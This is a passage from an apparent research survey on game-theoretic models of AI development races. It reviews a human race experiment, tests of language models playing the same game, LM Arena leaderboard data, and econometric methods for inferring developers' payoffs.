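A direct test of these models would need many AI races with known payoffs, but there has been only one race, and nobody knows its payoffs. The evidence therefore comes from small artificial races with known payoffs, whose players are not developers, and from records of real developers, whose payoffs we have to infer.

### People in a small race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play the two-company race described earlier. A Safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. The race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The prize is 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies share it. Only a winner then risks a setback, which wipes out everything it has earned.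 The probability of a setback is a maximum risk p times the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe.

This is a small Markov game whose state is three numbers: the rounds played so far, t, and the number of Unsafe choices each company has made, n₁ and n₂. Company 1's lead is 0.5(n₁ − n₂), its income so far is t + 1.4n₁ − 0.4n₂, and its risk if it wins now is pn₁/t. Nothing else about the past affects what can happen next. After five rounds there are only 36 possible states. The participants could see both companies' progress, income and risk.

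Suppose first that each player must choose one action for the whole race. If both always play Safe, each expects 59 points. A player who switches to always playing Unsafe wins the whole prize and expects 121.6(1 − p), so mutual Safe play is an equilibrium if p is at least 0.515. If both always play Unsafe, each expects 68(1 − p). A player who switches to Safe expects 5.4, so mutual Unsafe play is an equilibrium if p is at most 0.921. Between these thresholds both are equilibria, just as racing and pacing are both equilibria between the two cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's game.

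The thresholds no longer apply if players can change their action during the race. Against a rival that is always Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins by half a step. When p is 0.9, this is worth about 99 points in a nine-round race, compared with 59 for staying Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the rival's previous choice, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With all four strategies available, every equilibrium leads to constant Unsafe play when p is 0.1 or 0.6. When p is 0.9, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other.

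Even that is not an equilibrium of the full race. A player who deviates by choosing Unsafe once, in round five, expects about 61 points instead of 59, because 20% of races end in that round, before the rival can respond. The paper does not solve for a Markov perfect equilibrium of the full race, so the experiment cannot show whether people play one.

Of 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. The results did not support the preregistered prediction that participants would choose Safe more often when p was 0.9 than when it was 0.6. From the second round on, both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. A third group, added later with a p of 0.1, chose it 64 percent of the time. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured beforehand by a choice among gambles, did not predict their behaviour either.

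The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 choices. After a participant chose Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. The odds were also higher for participants who had fallen behind, by about a third for each step after a round in which both players chose Safe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the regression leaves out the participant's first choice. The estimated relationship reverses after a participant chooses Unsafe, when those who were behind were slightly less likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han describe the estimates as associations, not causal effects.

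The participants' response to their rival's last choice is hard to explain with Markov policies. Given t, n₁ and n₂, which company chose Unsafe most recently doesn't affect the future, so a player with a Markov policy would ignore it. The participants seem instead to have rewarded and punished their rivals, as people often do in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The evidence is not conclusive, because the regression controls for the lead but not for the whole state. In a second regression, which allows each pair its own baseline, the coefficient for the rival's last choice falls from 0.61 to 0.28 and is no longer clearly different from zero.

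In the model, only winners can suffer the setback, so a player could avoid it by staying just behind the leader. Staying behind would not protect a real developer from a catastrophe caused by the leader.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models in this game, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

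The next table shows how Unsafe play changed with the maximum risk. It includes the main prediction of an evolutionary model in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. The figures for each language model come from only ten races per risk level.

| Maximum risk | Evolutionary model | People | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% | 12% | 58% | 100% |
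| 60% | 98% | 56% | 15% | 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% | 15% | 57% | 54% |

Neither people nor these models switched from Unsafe to Safe as sharply as the evolutionary model predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han could bring the evolutionary model closer to the human data only by making its players respond very weakly to payoffs. At the fitted response strength, a player that compares its strategy with one earning 50 points more has only a 62 percent chance of adopting it. The closer fit therefore comes mostly from counting much of human behaviour as noise.

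Claude Opus 5 behaved differently from the models in the table. It chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Since it chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time on average, it must have mostly chosen Safe at the middle level too. It therefore mostly chose Unsafe where mutual safety is not an equilibrium and Safe where it is, which matches the thresholds for unconditional play. But a model playing against a copy of itself has an easier coordination problem than two rival companies do.

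People also varied much more than the models did. Grouping five-round histories by similarity produced eleven recurring patterns, all of which occurred among people. Claude Opus 5's races all fell into two of these patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but about half of its histories matched none of the eleven. A model with a human-like average may therefore still be a poor substitute for a group of people.

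The wording of the prompt could affect the models' choices more than the payoffs did. In a separate test, models were told how willing their company's executive was to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-5-nano the increase was about 50 points, while changing the actual risk from 10 to 90 percent changed its behaviour by 2 points. Anyone who simulates AI companies with language models could therefore make the simulated industry safe or reckless by rewording the prompt.

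It is also unclear how well the models understood the race, because the comprehension test used a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a choice changes the state and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. A model that cannot update the state cannot reliably follow a Markov policy, because such a policy bases each choice on the current state.

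In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. These results give little support to the idea that each additional rival makes the race worse, but they are also weak evidence against it, because the payoffs in each round change with the number of players.

### What leaderboards can show

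Raman and colleagues collected LM Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Besides the narrowing gaps mentioned earlier, they found that the number of developers within 100 points of the leader had grown 2.4-fold since July 2024. A model 100 points behind the leader still wins about 36 percent of comparisons with it, so more developers now have a model that voters often prefer to the best one. Customers' use has also become less concentrated on OpenRouter, where the effective number of developers (the number of equally large developers that would give the same concentration) grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

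Developers still differ in which fields they are strong in. Their profiles of strengths and weaknesses were hardly more alike than if the researchers had shuffled the scores among the developers. In 29 of 104 developer-field pairs, the developer did better than its overall strength would predict in every quarter, or worse in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was consistently better at creative writing than its overall rating suggests.

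If the frontier is this crowded, a leader can seldom slow down for long before a rival catches up. The situation is then closer to a tie in Fudenberg and Koh's game, where one firm's pause does nothing for safety if another races. But votes measure which answers people like, so a developer could match its rivals in votes while its model is far better at cyberattacks or AI research. It could also have a stronger model that it has not released.

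The data give much weaker evidence about strategy. A developer that ignored its rivals and simply worked on whatever its models do worst would also improve most in the fields where it lags. Raman and colleagues find that catching up depends mainly on a developer's own weakness in a field, not on having an unusually strong rival there. Their theoretical model doesn't require foresight either, because its developers maximise only their current payoff, as if γ were zero. Raman and colleagues make no claim about what causes the pattern.

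Some of the apparent catching up could also be due to chance. If a model's rating is too low by chance, its gap to the leader looks too large, and so does the improvement when its successor comes out. Raman and colleagues used two independent halves of a set of votes to estimate that chance alone would produce a coefficient of about 0.10, well below the 0.48 they found. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

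### Estimating payoffs from choices

Economists who study other industries also have to infer what firms want from what they do. Most use a framework from Ericson and Pakes (1995), as Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan explain in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021). It is a Markov game in which each firm makes two decisions per period. One, such as setting a price, affects only current profit. The other is an investment that also changes the future state. Firm i's profit is

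rᵢ(x) − cᵢ(aᵢ, x),

where x is the state, aᵢ is the investment, rᵢ is the income from the period's price competition, and cᵢ is the cost of investing. For an AI developer, the first decision might be the price of API access and the second a training run. The survey's applications include competition between Intel and AMD in microprocessors, which resembles AI development in having few firms and a moving technological frontier.

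Bajari, Benkard and Levin (2007), in *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition*, estimate the payoffs in such a model without solving the game. They first estimate from the data what firms do in each state and how the state changes. They then simulate what a firm would earn if it kept to its policy or departed from it, and look for payoffs that would make the observed policies best responses to one another. The obvious alternative is to guess the payoffs, solve the game, compare the result with the data and try again, but this is slow, and the game may have several equilibria for each guess.

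We can see how this works in the earlier game with a frontier lab F, a hybrid H and an open-source project O. Suppose we observe the behaviour of Equilibrium 1, in which F always races, H opens only when F leads, and O then builds on the release. We know everything except H's cost of opening, c. When F leads, opening lowers the chance that F still leads next period by 40 percentage points, and H is better off by 3 + c when the developers are level. If H is playing a best response, then

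0.882 × 0.4 × (3 + c) ≥ c,

so c is at most about 1.64. H's choice to stay closed when the developers are level tells us only that c is above −0.24. The true value was 1, so the method gives a correct range but not a precise answer. To narrow the range, we would need to see H choose in more varied circumstances.

Such variety is scarce in AI because developers compete largely in one world market, which has one history. Studies of other industries often combine many separate markets and assume that firms follow the same equilibrium in all of them, as *The Use of Symmetry for Models with Variable-size Variables* (2023) describes. Raman and colleagues had 106 cases where a developer's best model changed, whereas even the modest three-developer game described earlier had 500 states. Estimating behaviour in each state would therefore have to rely heavily on assumptions about how similar states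 are related.

To test the model against real developers, a researcher would need quarterly data on each developer's internal capability, compute, income and costs, how it divided its compute between research, safety and customers, and which weights it released. Release dates, licences, prices and benchmark scores are public, but the division of compute and the capability of unreleased models mostly are not. Without cost data, researchers have to infer costs from developers' choices, as Jamison and Yu did in their model of openness.

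Even complete records would not show how large the hazard is. If there has been no catastrophe in twelve quarters, we can reject a constant risk above 22 percent per quarter with 95 percent confidence, but nearly all the risks under debate are lower than that. We could at most infer from developers' choices how large they believe the hazard is, and even that is hard to separate from their patience. For example, the lone developer in the toy game races if the discount factor γ is 0.5 and racing adds 8 percentage points of risk, but also if γ is 0.9 and racing adds only 2 points. Aguirregabiria and colleagues list the discount factor among the standard difficulties in estimating such games.

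### Objections to the model as a description

A game with several equilibria does not give a single prediction, but it may still rule out some outcomes. In the three-developer game, F races in both of the equilibria we examined, and below Fudenberg and Koh's lower cutoff no equilibrium has both firms pacing forever. Data can also help show which equilibrium developers are in. *Efficient and Convergent Sequential Pseudo-Likelihood Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games* (2019) assumes that one equilibrium produced the data, though the game may have others. Data help less with forecasting the effects of a new law, because the law may change what developers expect of each other and move them to a different equilibrium. A careful modeller would report the law's effect in each equilibrium they can find.

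A more serious problem is that nobody has estimated the payoffs and hazards. The best response is to rely on conclusions that hold over a wide range of values. Fudenberg and Koh's result that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain holds for a broad class of hazards, so it can inform decisions today. But Gan's estimate of how much of the danger comes from the contest between labs depends heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed, which nobody has measured.

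A company is also made up of people with different goals. Suppose three directors vote on whether to race, pause or publish. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers pausing, then publishing, then racing, and the third prefers publishing, then racing, then pausing. A majority then prefers racing to pausing, pausing to publishing, and publishing to racing, so no payoff function can describe the company's choices. Treating a developer as one player is more reasonable if a chief executive makes the final decision, or if everyone's income depends on the same profit. Otherwise the modeller can treat each director as a separate player. The race experiments didn't test the effect of disagreement within a company, because one person or one model made all of each company's decisions.

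Even a single decision-maker may not reason its way to an equilibrium, and AI developers give little sign of having done so. Companies have more at stake than £2 and can hire advisers, but they can't practise on earlier races. A modeller can drop the assumption of equilibrium and still use the game. Aguirregabiria and colleagues discuss models in which firms hold mistaken beliefs about their rivals. A modeller can also estimate how a rival behaves and calculate the best response.

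Most of the models leave out governments, investors and chip suppliers, all of whom can change the speed of a race. If an outsider follows a fixed rule, such as a government that requires a licence above a certain capability, we can build the rule into the transition kernel. An outsider that responds strategically has to become a player, such as a chip supplier that might favour a weaker lab to avoid depending on one large customer. Adding a government and a chip supplier with three options each would raise the number of joint actions in the earlier three-developer game from 5,832 to 52,488. We would also need to define payoffs for both, and a government's aims are probably harder to specify than a company's.

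Finally, the rules of the race may change faster than a stationary model allows. Raman and colleagues' data suggest that this has already happened, since their catch-up coefficient is 0.46 for releases in 2025 and 0.85 for releases in 2026. A model fitted to the first year would have underestimated how quickly developers caught up in the second. Adding compute or the date to the state, as described earlier, may account for some such changes. For changes that nobody foresees, the modeller can only re-estimate the game as new data arrive and avoid relying on its predictions for the distant future. This is a problem for a model of catastrophe, in which the value of the distant future gives developers their reason to hold back.
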